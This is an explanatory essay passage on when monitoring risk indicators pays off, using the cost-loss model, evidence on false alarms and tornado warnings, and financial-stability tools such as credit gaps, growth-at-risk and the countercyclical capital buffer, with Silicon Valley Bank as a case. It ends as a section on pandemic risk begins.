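In this invented example, a catastrophe would cost a country 1,000 units of money. Its chance is 0.2% in a calm year and 2% in a dangerous one, and one year in five is dangerous. For 5 units a year, the government can buy protection that halves the loss. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, including protection.

| Policy | Calm year | Dangerous year | Average per year |
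|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 2 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Always protect | 6 | 15 | 7.8 |
| Protect only in dangerous years | 2 | 15 | 4.6 |

A government that cannot tell the years apart does best by never protecting, at an average cost of 5.6 a year. If it can tell them apart, its average cost falls to 4.6. Being able to tell them apart is therefore worth 1.0 a year, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

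Paying for protection in dangerous years is worthwhile on average, even though 98% of those years pass without the catastrophe. In a typical century, the government would pay for protection in 20 years, spending 100 in total and averting an average loss of 200. But there is about a two-in-three chance that none of those 20 years brings the catastrophe, in which case the government will have spent 100 with no averted loss to show voters.

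With a perfect prediction, the government would buy protection only in the year of the catastrophe. Its average cost would fall to about 2.8, making the prediction worth about 2.8 a year. Knowing only whether the year is dangerous is worth more than a third of that.

Meteorologists have studied choices like this for about a century, using what they call the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it back to 1922. A user can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. If the probability of bad weather is q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so the user should pay whenever qL is greater than C, or

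q > C/L.

A user who knows only the event's average rate assigns it the same probability every day, and so should either always protect or never protect. In the invented country, protection costs 5 and averts a loss of 500, so the government should act when the probability exceeds 1%. The average rate of 0.56% is below that threshold. Monitoring is valuable here because the calm rate is also below the threshold but the dangerous rate is above it.

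Monitoring would change nothing if protection cost less than 1, because the government should then buy it every year, or more than 10, because it should then never buy it. Between those prices, the value of knowing the state rises to a peak of 1.44, when protection costs 2.8, and then falls. At the peak, C/L is 0.56%, the same as the average rate. Richardson shows that the relative value of a weather forecast also peaks for the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the average frequency of the event. Without a forecast, that user has no reason to prefer always protecting to never protecting, and so has the most to gain from one.

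Real cost-loss ratios tend to be low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users should act on probabilities far below one half, so a yes-or-no forecast may be of little use to them. In tests of forecasts one day ahead, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that a single yes-or-no forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56. A set of many forecasts, which gives probabilities, had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. People who face a catastrophe usually have low ratios too, so they need to know when a small probability has risen somewhat.

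Engineers have applied the same rule to structures. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) estimates the chance of collapse from the state of the bridge and recommends a warning once the expected loss exceeds the cost of warning. It also counts the value of being able to decide again later, which can justify waiting.

### When the indicator is wrong

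Let s be the detection rate, the share of dangerous years in which the indicator signals danger, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of calm years in which it does the same. Protection in a dangerous year saves 10 and costs 5, a net gain of 5. In a calm year it saves 1 and costs 5, a net loss of 4. The value of the indicator per year is therefore

0.2 × s × 5 − 0.8 × f × 4 = s − 3.2f.

With perfect detection and no false alarms, this gives 1.0, as before. With a detection rate of 80%, the indicator is worthless once the false-alarm rate reaches 25%. False alarms matter this much because calm years are four times as common as dangerous ones.

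Most indicators can be more or less sensitive, depending on where the government sets the threshold. Here are three possible settings of one imaginary indicator:

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 35% | −0.17 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 0.48 |
| Strict | 50% | 3% | 0.40 |

The sensitive setting misses almost no dangerous years, but a government that followed it would do worse than one with no indicator. *Decisions decisions*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), advises users in this position to go back to acting on the average frequency. The strict setting misses half the dangerous years but is nearly as good as the middle one.

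The government has to know s and f to choose a setting. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns that users may get less than the potential value of a forecast if conditions change, or if they set their threshold from too small a sample. For a rare catastrophe, the sample is always too small. But s and f describe how well the indicator follows the state of the driver, and engineers can check that by comparing the indicator's readings with a more thorough inspection, without waiting for a disaster.

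They cannot so easily check whether a "dangerous" year really has a 2% risk, because that figure comes from a risk model. If the true figure were 1%, protection in a dangerous year would save only what it cost, so even a perfect indicator would be worth nothing.

### What has to be true for monitoring to pay

The calculation can be written more generally. Let d be the share of dangerous years, p₁ and p₀ the chance of the catastrophe in a dangerous and a calm year, A the loss that protection averts, and C its cost. For a government that would otherwise not protect, the value of the indicator is

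V = d·s·(p₁A − C) − (1 − d)·f·(C − p₀A).

The rate has to vary. If p₁ and p₀ are equal, protection is worth buying either in every year or in none, so monitoring is worth nothing and the government has only to choose between permanent protection and no protection. It might still pay for a single study to find out what the constant rate is, since the answer could change that choice. But it would have no reason to repeat the study every year. The variation also has to be large enough to cross the threshold C/L. A rise from 0.2% to 0.8% would quadruple the risk and still leave the best choice unchanged. (If the rate is constant but the damage varies, for example because a city grows, the same reasoning applies to the damage.)

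The indicator has to follow the rate closely enough for the gains from detection to exceed the losses from false alarms. If an indicator signals danger equally often in calm and dangerous years, s equals f, and the government would do better to ignore it.

An action also has to be available, because A is zero if nothing can be done about the danger. The action need not be drastic. Slides on OceanExpert describe the notices that Japan's meteorological agency issues about the Nankai Trough, an offshore fault capable of a very large earthquake. After an anomaly, a committee of experts meets, and the agency may announce that a great earthquake is more likely than usual, without giving a date. It asks people to review their preparations and be ready to evacuate at once if the earthquake comes. This takes a household very little effort or money, so it makes sense even at a low probability.

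The action has to take effect in time. Suppose the protection in the example takes six months to put in place and still costs 5 for the year. It would then save only 5 in a dangerous year instead of 10, so monitoring would have no value. If dangerous periods lasted ten years, the same delay would lose only a tenth of the gain. Slow drivers are therefore easier to use than fast ones, because a government can take months to respond and still keep most of the benefit.

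Finally, an indicator is useful only if someone acts on its warnings. If the government responds to only half of them, the indicator is worth half as much, but monitoring costs the same. At the middle setting in the table, the value would fall from 0.48 to 0.24, so a monitoring programme that cost 0.3 a year would cost more than it is worth.

A warning may not lead to action. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) cites decades of findings that an alert rarely guarantees that people protect themselves. Whether they do depends on how specific, credible and clear the message is. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses decision theory to re-examine the warnings before Pearl Harbor, says decision-makers generally want to put off commitment until it is essential. This gives their analysts a reason to hold back a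 warning. Setting a threshold and the action it triggers in advance should make the decision harder to put off, though a government can always change its mind.

### Finding out what to reduce

So far we have used the driver only to time the protection. An indicator that doesn't cause the danger would work equally well for that, provided it distinguished dangerous years from calm ones. But if the government knows what makes a year dangerous, it can try to make such years less frequent.

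If it halved their share, from one in five to one in ten, the average cost without any protection would fall from 5.6 to 3.8. That saves 1.8 a year, more than the 1.0 saved by using a perfect indicator to time the protection. Sutter and Simmons (2010) compare severe weather with illness, which physicians must understand to treat successfully. Most American tornado deaths have occurred in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). Nobody can stop a tornado, but a county that knows this has an idea of where to build shelters, even if it doesn't know when the next one will come.

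Tracking the driver also shows whether the effort has worked, which counting catastrophes would hardly ever show. Halving the share of dangerous years lowers the average rate from 0.56% to 0.38%. Detecting that drop by counting catastrophes would take about 12,600 years, by the same standards of proof that gave 1,200 years for a doubling of a town's earthquake rate. Counting dangerous years instead would take about 109 years, if observers could classify each year without error. Changes in many drivers can be detected much sooner. For example, a council that pays to strengthen brick houses can count the strengthened houses after a year.

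The weak point is again the risk model. If a tracked factor is only a sign of the danger and not a cause, improving it would not reduce the danger. Where possible, comparing places that reduced the factor with similar places that did not would help show whether it is a cause.

### Would permanent protection be cheaper?

Engineers in earthquake-prone regions strengthen buildings without waiting for a year when the danger is higher, and a critic of monitoring could argue that other fields should do the same.

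Permanent protection is sometimes better than monitoring. Suppose the invented country could also halve its losses permanently, through stronger buildings, at a cost of k a year. The total would be k + 2.8, which is less than the 4.6 of the monitored policy whenever k is below 1.8. The temporary protection costs an average of only 1 a year, because the government pays 5 for it one year in five. A permanent measure can be better even at a higher average cost because it also works in calm years, when nearly three in ten of the catastrophes occur. Once the buildings are stronger, the catastrophe costs only 500, so the temporary protection would save an average of 5 in a dangerous year. That only equals its price, so the government would gain nothing by tracking the indicator.

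The case for permanent protection gets stronger as the possible loss grows. If the catastrophe cost more than 5,000 instead of 1,000, the original protection would pay for itself even in calm years, so the government should buy it every year. People who worry about the worst catastrophes therefore have reason to prefer permanent measures where these are cheap.

But the worst catastrophes also justify measures that are too expensive to keep up permanently, such as evacuating a city or closing an industry. If every cost and loss in the example were a hundred times larger, monitoring would be worth 100 a year. A sensible government would adopt the cheap measures permanently and use monitoring to decide when to add the expensive ones. It would also recalculate the value of monitoring after each permanent measure, since each one leaves a smaller loss to prevent.

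Permanent precautions also need someone willing to pay for them. A political scientist writing on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, notes that San Francisco has strict laws to protect hospitals and schools from earthquakes, but that the public shows little general demand for preventive policies. Voters who will not pay for a safer building code might pay for a temporary measure after a warning, or they might refuse that too.

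### Warnings with nothing after them

An indicator that tracks risk correctly can still lose the public's trust. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By this count, about three in four of its warnings are false alarms. For a perfect indicator of dangerous years in the invented country, the share would be 98%, because no catastrophe would follow those warnings. If people stop listening after too many false alarms, they are especially likely to ignore warnings from this kind of monitoring.

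Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and they disagree about how large it is. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared American tornado casualties in areas with different records of false alarms. They found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for the strength of the tornadoes and the length of the warning. But they had no data on whether people had taken shelter.

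Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, studied how false alarms affect people's response to tornado warnings, using surveys completed within a month of each storm. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. Yet they did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. It is hard to see how people could tire of false alarms they hadn't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

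Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the Southeast and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm ratio and what people did. The survey may have missed a link because the ratio was high almost everywhere, averaging nearly 90%. People who believed false alarms were frequent were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. By contrast, a study of flood evacuations summarised on PreventionWeb found that people who believed false alarms were common were less likely to leave, though their beliefs had no significant relationship to the actual ratio.

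Places with many false alarms differ from other places in many ways, so an experiment is more informative. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave 2,000 people in the UK a game with ten seasons. In each season, players saw a forecast of extreme climate and said how many of their 500 points they would give up for full protection. Some players saw accurate forecasts, while others saw ones that often exaggerated the risk. In the last season, players who had seen the exaggerated forecasts offered an average of 305 points after a warning, compared with 330 among those who had seen accurate ones.

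The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was therefore real but small, about 8%. It also lasted, since false alarms in the first seasons reduced the final payment about as much as recent ones. The probability stated in the forecast mattered more than the history of false alarms, and players still paid more when that probability was higher, even after many exaggerated warnings. If a real government's response fell by 8%, monitoring would keep most of its value. But half of all seasons in the game were extreme, so nobody had to keep paying through decades in which nothing happened. The effect could be considerably larger for a rare catastrophe.

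The experiment supports publishing the probability along with the warning. People who have heard that the chance is 2% have less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens. Explaining the decision afterwards also helps. In June 2026, Wellington in New Zealand declared an emergency because huge waves were forecast, and hundreds of people left their homes. The waves came, but the damage was limited, and commentators asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) argue in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that people generally keep responding to warnings if they understand the reasons for them. They want a public review after every such event.

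They also describe a problem that better forecasts would not solve. Two months earlier, when a cyclone threatened the North Island, a local mayor refused to join other councils in declaring an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. They call this a loss of trust in institutions rather than fatigue with warnings. People who have lost trust in a government for political reasons may ignore even its first warning.

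### What people do when the indicator is quiet

People may also take a quiet indicator as proof of safety, as some L'Aquila residents did with official reassurance before the earthquake. At the middle setting in the table, a quiet reading lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.56% to about 0.3%. This is still higher than the 0.2% chance in a truly calm year, because some dangerous years also produce quiet readings.

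If people respond to a low reading by building on riskier land or dropping their own precautions, the expected loss in quiet years goes up. An increase of about a fifth would cancel the benefit of the indicator. Some relaxation is reasonable, since the risk is lower and caution costs money, but relaxing more than the reading justifies does harm.

In an experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, players with accurate forecasts offered 170 points for protection when there was no warning, about half of what they offered after one. But the stated risk was also much lower in seasons without a warning, and most players still offered more than the expected loss, so they did not treat the absence of a warning as a guarantee of safety. However, the game showed players the probability at every decision, while a mayor or a bank manager may remember only that there was no warning.

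Permanent protection can cause the same problem. In what geographers call the levee effect, a flood wall keeps out small floods, so people build behind it, and the rare flood that comes over the top does more damage than it would have done before the wall was built. The objection is therefore a reason to state the remaining risk when the indicator gives no warning, and to keep basic standards, such as building codes, in force whatever the reading. It is not a reason to prefer flood walls to flood warnings.

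### When officials are judged by the indicator

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The town's safety certificates would become a poor guide to whether its walls are safe if the council rewarded inspectors for each one they issued.

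Tornado warnings show a mild form of the problem. The National Weather Service evaluates its forecasters and offices partly on false alarms and missed tornadoes. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 the share of warnings that are false alarms has fallen, but forecasters have detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given shorter notice. The researchers attribute these changes to a greater emphasis on reducing false alarms, which forecasters can do by issuing fewer warnings.

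That may have been a good trade. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that reducing false alarms had merit, given the higher death tolls in areas that have many of them. But the false-alarm ratio alone no longer shows whether forecasting has improved, because it also falls when forecasters become more reluctant to issue warnings. Richardson shows that a forecast's value depends on two independent measures of quality, such as the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so an office that reports only one can improve its score while its warnings become less useful. Trainor and colleagues add that neither score measures whether people take shelter, which is the purpose of the warnings.

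Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, especially if the people measuring them do not answer to those whom the results embarrass. The council could also hire an outside engineer to open up the walls of a random sample of certified houses. Such checks may be worth their cost. If officials in the invented country learned to stop the indicator from signalling danger in half of the dangerous years it now detects, its detection rate would fall from 80% to 40% and its value from 0.48 to 0.08. The government could therefore spend up to 0.40 a year on audits that prevented this.

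## Has tracking weaknesses in the financial system given useful warning of crises?

Financial supervisors have better data for tracking the causes of crises than seismologists or climate scientists have for the risks they study. Every quarter, banks report what they own and owe, and dozens of countries have had banking crises since 1950, so researchers can test a warning sign against many of them. Yet supervisors mostly do not try to predict which event will set off the next crisis.

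*Financial Stability Monitoring* (Adrian, Covitz and Liang, 2013), a paper by three economists then at the US Federal Reserve, divides the causes of a crisis into shocks and vulnerabilities. Shocks are triggers, such as a rogue trader's losses, a wave of mortgage defaults or a crisis abroad, and are hard to predict. Vulnerabilities determine how far a shock spreads. The boundary is not always sharp. For example, inflated house prices are a vulnerability, but a sudden fall in those prices is a shock.

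Their programme tracks five vulnerabilities. Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its capital, the money its shareholders stand to lose. Maturity transformation is funding long-term assets with money that lenders can soon withdraw. Interconnectedness is the network of loans and contracts through which one firm's losses reach others. The fourth vulnerability is complexity, which makes it hard to see who is exposed. The fifth is the pricing of risk, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets. When they demand little, asset prices are high and have further to fall.

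### How a small loss becomes a run and a fire sale

An imaginary bank has 5 units of capital and 95 of deposits. It holds 10 units of cash and 90 of long-term bonds, so its assets are 20 times its capital.

| Step | Cash | Bonds | Deposits | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 10 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Bonds lose 3% of their value | 10 | 87.3 | 95 | 2.3 |
| Depositors withdraw 20 | 0 | 76.2 | 75 | 1.2 |
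| Remaining bonds valued at the fire-sale price | 0 | 68.6 | 75 | −6.4 |

A 3% loss on the bonds removes more than half of the capital. Uninsured depositors notice and withdraw 20. The bank pays the first 10 in cash and has to sell bonds at once to pay the rest. Buyers know the bank is desperate and pay 10% less than the bonds were worth the day before, which economists call a fire sale. If the bank then has to value its other bonds at the new price, it is insolvent. The depositors who left early were right to leave, even though the bank might have survived if everyone had stayed.

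A second bank with the same balance sheet, whose depositors have not run, has the same shortfall of 6.4 once it values its bonds at the fire-sale price. If its depositors know this, they will run too. If either bank had started with 15 units of capital and 85 of deposits, it could have valued all its bonds at that price and still had 3.6 units of capital left.

Banks have too little reason to prevent this on their own. As Adrian and colleagues point out, a bank that borrows more considers its own risk of bankruptcy but not the losses its fire sale would cause elsewhere. The problem gets worse when markets are calm, because measured risk is low, lenders relax their limits, and firms take on more debt. A measure of current market turbulence can therefore be at its lowest while vulnerabilities are growing.

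### The readings in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Framework* sorts vulnerabilities into four categories: high asset valuations, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding risks (the danger of runs). It has no separate category for interconnectedness or complexity.

*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report. According to the summary, valuations were near the top of their historical range in most markets, while overall borrowing by businesses and households was moderate. Banks' capital was close to record levels, but they still had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets. Hedge funds had their highest leverage since the data began in 2013, most of it in a small number of funds. Funding risks were moderate.

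The report also examined borrowing to build data centres for artificial intelligence. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. Such borrowing made up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), seven large technology companies had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets, but also more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start. An indicator that counted only balance-sheet debt would leave out roughly three quarters of these obligations.

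The report's survey of market participants received more attention. Eighty-seven per cent of the 23 respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Their answers are weaker evidence than the debt figures because they were largely guessing at the next shock. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gave a more useful warning by describing how a shock might spread. According to Mint, he is concerned that a reversal in AI investment could force heavily indebted hedge funds to sell assets quickly, as the imaginary bank did.

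The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty, uses the same framework. Tobias Adrian, who co-wrote *Financial Stability Monitoring*, now heads its capital markets department. In the IMF's *3Q Global Financial Stability Report* (2026), he noted in April that markets had so far absorbed the shock of the war in the Middle East, and he listed the vulnerabilities that could turn further stress into instability. The October report named three possible shocks: a fall in AI-related share prices, a jump in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) quotes the IMF's view that these would not necessarily threaten stability on their own but could if financial weaknesses amplified them.

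One of the three was already under way. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen from 4.24% to 5.22% in six months, according to Global News' *IMF warns about major economic risks* (2026). The IMF concluded that high public debt made a disorderly rise in yields more likely, but such a claim can be tested only if it includes a number.

### The worst one year in twenty

Growth-at-risk is the rate of growth that an economy has only a 5% chance of falling below in the coming year. If a country's growth-at-risk is −2%, its economy has a 5% chance of shrinking by more than 2% that year.

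Economists estimate it by quantile regression. They list many past quarters, with the state of financial markets in each, x, and the growth that followed, y. An ordinary regression draws a line through the middle of the points. Quantile regression draws a line a + bx low down among them, by choosing a and b to minimise a lopsided penalty. Each point above the line costs 0.05 times its distance from the line, and each point below costs 0.95 times its distance. Suppose a share f of the points lies below. Raising the line slightly adds 0.95f to the average penalty and saves 0.05(1 − f), so the line is at its best height when

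0.95f = 0.05(1 − f), which gives f = 0.05.

The line therefore has 5% of past outcomes below it, and the estimate is its height at today's value of x. Analysts usually repeat this for other percentages and fit a smooth curve through the results to get a distribution of possible growth rates.

*Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) applied the method to US data from 1973 to 2015. When financial conditions tightened, bad outcomes for growth became much worse, while good ones hardly changed. A forecast of average growth would have hidden most of this. In October 2025, the IMF used its growth-at-risk measures to judge that global stability risks were still elevated, although markets looked calm.

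But tight conditions often mean that trouble has already started, so the warning may come late. A later study, *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (2022), looked further ahead in 11 advanced economies. It found, as the framework predicts, that easy financial conditions reduce the danger over the next few quarters but increase it after that, especially when credit is growing fast.

The estimates are also less certain than they look. Only about nine of the 172 quarters between 1973 and 2015 lie below a 5% line, and several of those belong to the same recession. In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested many financial and economic variables in 13 advanced economies, including on data not used to fit the models. They found none that gave robust and precise advance warning of very bad outcomes, and financial variables added little to the information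 in ordinary economic data. Growth-at-risk is a useful way to state a risk so that others can check it, but a small change in it may be noise.

### How far credit has risen above its trend

The credit gap, a simpler measure, is the ratio of private debt to national income minus that ratio's long-run trend. If households and businesses owe 160% of a year's national income and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 percentage points.

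Most of the difficulty is in the trend. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, uses a method called the Hodrick–Prescott filter. If c is the credit ratio in each quarter and g the trend, the filter picks the values of g that minimise

Σ(cₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ₊₁ − gₜ) − (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum penalises distance between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. A larger λ gives a straighter trend. Economists who study ordinary business cycles with quarterly data set λ to 1,600. The BIS uses 400,000, assuming that credit cycles last about four times as long. It also calculates each quarter's trend using only data up to that quarter, because a supervisor would not have had later data at the time.

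Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, compared two versions of the US gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend, one calculated from the data supervisors had at the time and the other from the full record. The revisions were as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data change the estimated trend at the end of a series. Economists at the BIS have replied that the first estimate need not match the final one as long as it tends to be high before crises. This is a sound reply, but it means the gap can serve only as an indicator, not as a measure of how much debt an economy can safely carry. A long boom also raises the trend, so the gap can stay negative for years after a crash, when a new boom may already have begun.

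### Did the signals come before the crises?

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It placed a country in a "red zone" if, over the previous three years, credit to businesses or households had grown faster than in about four fifths of the sample and the matching asset prices (shares for businesses, houses for households) had grown faster than in about two thirds. A country in the red zone had about a 40% chance of a crisis within three years, compared with about 7% when neither credit nor prices had risen unusually fast.

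If the risk is the same every year, these figures correspond to about 16% and 2% a year. That difference is large enough to justify some precautions in the red zone that would not be worthwhile elsewhere.

Two features of the study make the result look stronger than it would have been in practice. The study calculates its cut-offs from the whole sample, so a regulator in 1985 could not have known them. Many of the crises also began together in 2007 and 2008, after credit booms with shared causes, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate crises would.

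A stricter test fits a model using only the data available at a certain date, uses it to predict the next period, then moves the date forward. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2019), in *Does Machine Learning Help Us Predict Banking Crises?*, ran this test on 45 years of data from advanced economies. The machine-learning models fitted past crises closely but predicted later ones less well than a logit model, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability. The logit model would have given advance warning of the 2007–2008 crisis in many countries. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2023) found that machine learning did better than logit, using data from 17 countries going back to 1870. The longer history gave the models more crises to learn from, but in much of the testing they could also use later crises to predict earlier ones, which no supervisor can do. Both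 studies found rapid credit growth among the most important predictors, so the disagreement over methods matters less for supervisors than it may seem.

The 2008 crisis also tested the use of gaps in credit and asset prices as warning signs, which Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the BIS had proposed in 2002. *Assessing the Risk of Banking Crises – Revisited* (Borio and Drehmann 2009) found that such indicators had given a fairly good signal for several of the countries in trouble. They worked less well for countries such as Germany and Switzerland, whose banks lost heavily on American assets without a credit boom at home, because national indicators can't detect risks from banks' foreign assets.

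Rose and Spiegel (2012) were more pessimistic. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, they compared how badly the crisis hit 107 countries, using output, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings. They could not link most of the commonly blamed conditions to how badly a country was hit, and they doubted that a model that fails to identify which countries a crisis will hit could predict its timing. However, their measure of harm includes countries that suffered because foreign customers stopped buying their exports, which domestic credit indicators should not be expected to detect. Their result is strong evidence against using such indicators to rank countries by how badly a global crisis will hurt them, and weaker evidence against using them to judge whether a country's own banks are becoming fragile.

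The credit indicators therefore provide information about risk over several years, but the people who publish official warnings can still miss the danger. In 2006 the IMF argued in its stability report that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading credit risk among many investors. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2011 that the IMF had given few clear warnings before the crash, and blamed groupthink among other causes.

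### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital.

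On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning. The two amounts together were about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Supervisors had noticed the general problem. On 6 March, Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the agency that insures American bank deposits, said publicly that banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their securities. Identifying the banks in most danger was harder. After SVB failed, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* that about one in ten American banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, but only one in a hundred relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Ranking banks on both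 measures together would have put SVB near the top, and banks already reported the data needed to estimate them, although it would have been harder to choose these two indicators before the failure.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by Barr, of its own conduct. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021, supervisors had criticised how the bank tested its ability to survive heavy withdrawals. They had noted weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. When the run began, they planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk and were still preparing an enforcement agreement.

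This was mainly a failure to act on weaknesses that supervisors had detected. Barr's review attributed part of the delay to a culture in which supervisors needed more and more evidence before acting, and part to looser rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2019 for banks of SVB's size. There were also failures of detection, as supervisors underestimated how quickly SVB was becoming more fragile as it grew, and few people expected depositors to leave so fast.

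The Federal Reserve's stress tests, which calculate how banks would fare in a hypothetical recession, would not have helped either. SVB was not due to take one until 2024, and the main scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. The Federal Reserve says its assessment of vulnerabilities informs these scenarios, so the tests may also miss a vulnerability that the assessment underrates.

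SVB's managers also manipulated one of the indicators. When the bank's model showed too much exposure to interest rates in 2022, they changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk.

### A buffer that rises with the credit gap

The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the international Basel III rules, applies the idea of a preset threshold to bank capital. Regulators raise the capital requirement during credit booms so that banks enter a crisis with more capital, and lower it when banks suffer losses so that they can keep lending.

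The Basel guide ties the buffer to the credit gap. It is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and reaches 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more) when the gap is 10 or above. Between those points,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8.

A credit gap of 6 percentage points gives a buffer of 1.25%. Banks normally get up to a year to meet an increase in the buffer, while a reduction can take effect at once. The credit gap often widens for years before a crisis, which leaves time for this delay.

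But the formula is only a guide, and national authorities can ignore it. The Federal Reserve had never set its buffer above zero when SVB failed, and a bank of SVB's size would have been exempt anyway. Discretion lets authorities disregard a misleading gap, but it also makes it possible again to delay raising the buffer.

Evidence on the effects comes from a few countries, including Switzerland, which introduced a capital buffer for home loans in 2013. Basten (2020), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, compared offers from different Swiss banks to the same households. Banks with little spare capital, and those that specialised in mortgages, raised their prices more than others. This moved lending towards banks better able to bear losses but did not discourage the riskiest borrowers.

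Since 2000, Spain had used an older scheme that made banks set aside extra reserves in good years. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that in the crisis, firms whose banks had built up larger reserves kept more of their credit and workers. The reserves reduced the harm, but Spain still had a severe banking crisis.

The Bank of England cut its buffer requirement for banks from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and estimated that this could support up to £190 billion of lending. It is hard to tell how much the cut actually affected lending, because the government guaranteed many loans at the same time.

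### The price of a safer system

Adrian and colleagues accept that reducing vulnerabilities has a cost in normal times. They write p for the price of risk, which determines how expensive credit is, s for the size of the shock and v for the vulnerability of the system. They assume that p rises with s, that it rises faster when v is high, and that when s is small, p is lower in a more vulnerable system. One simple formula with all three properties is

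p = p₀ + s + v(s − s\*).

A system with more leverage and more short-term debt offers cheaper credit when the shock is smaller than s\*, because the last term is then negative, but much more expensive credit when the shock is larger. Regulation that lowers v therefore raises borrowing costs a little in most years to avoid a much larger increase in a crisis.

The Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, estimated in 2010 that each extra percentage point of capital raises the interest rate on loans by about 0.13 points. A full 2.5% buffer would add about a third of a point, or roughly $1,000 a year on a $300,000 loan. Whether the buffer is worth that depends on how much it reduces the chance and cost of a crisis, which is much less certain than its effect on loan rates.

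Adrian and colleagues cite Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig's argument that requiring banks to hold more capital does not necessarily make lending more expensive. A bank with more capital is a safer investment, so its shareholders should accept a lower return. If Admati and Hellwig are right, the case for requiring high capital every year is stronger, and regulators have less need to use an indicator to decide when to raise it.

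Some regulators have partly adopted that position. In 2019 the Bank of England raised the buffer it aims to set in ordinary conditions from about 1% to about 2%, but the increase had not taken effect when the pandemic arrived a few months later. Most countries had set their buffers at zero because their credit gaps were too small to justify more, so they had nothing to release when the pandemic hit.

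## Can the risk of a new pandemic be tracked before an outbreak begins?

Virologists have identified only a tiny fraction of the viruses that animals carry, most of which will never infect a person. But virologists understand the steps by which an animal virus can cause a pandemic, and they know many of the conditions that make each step more likely.

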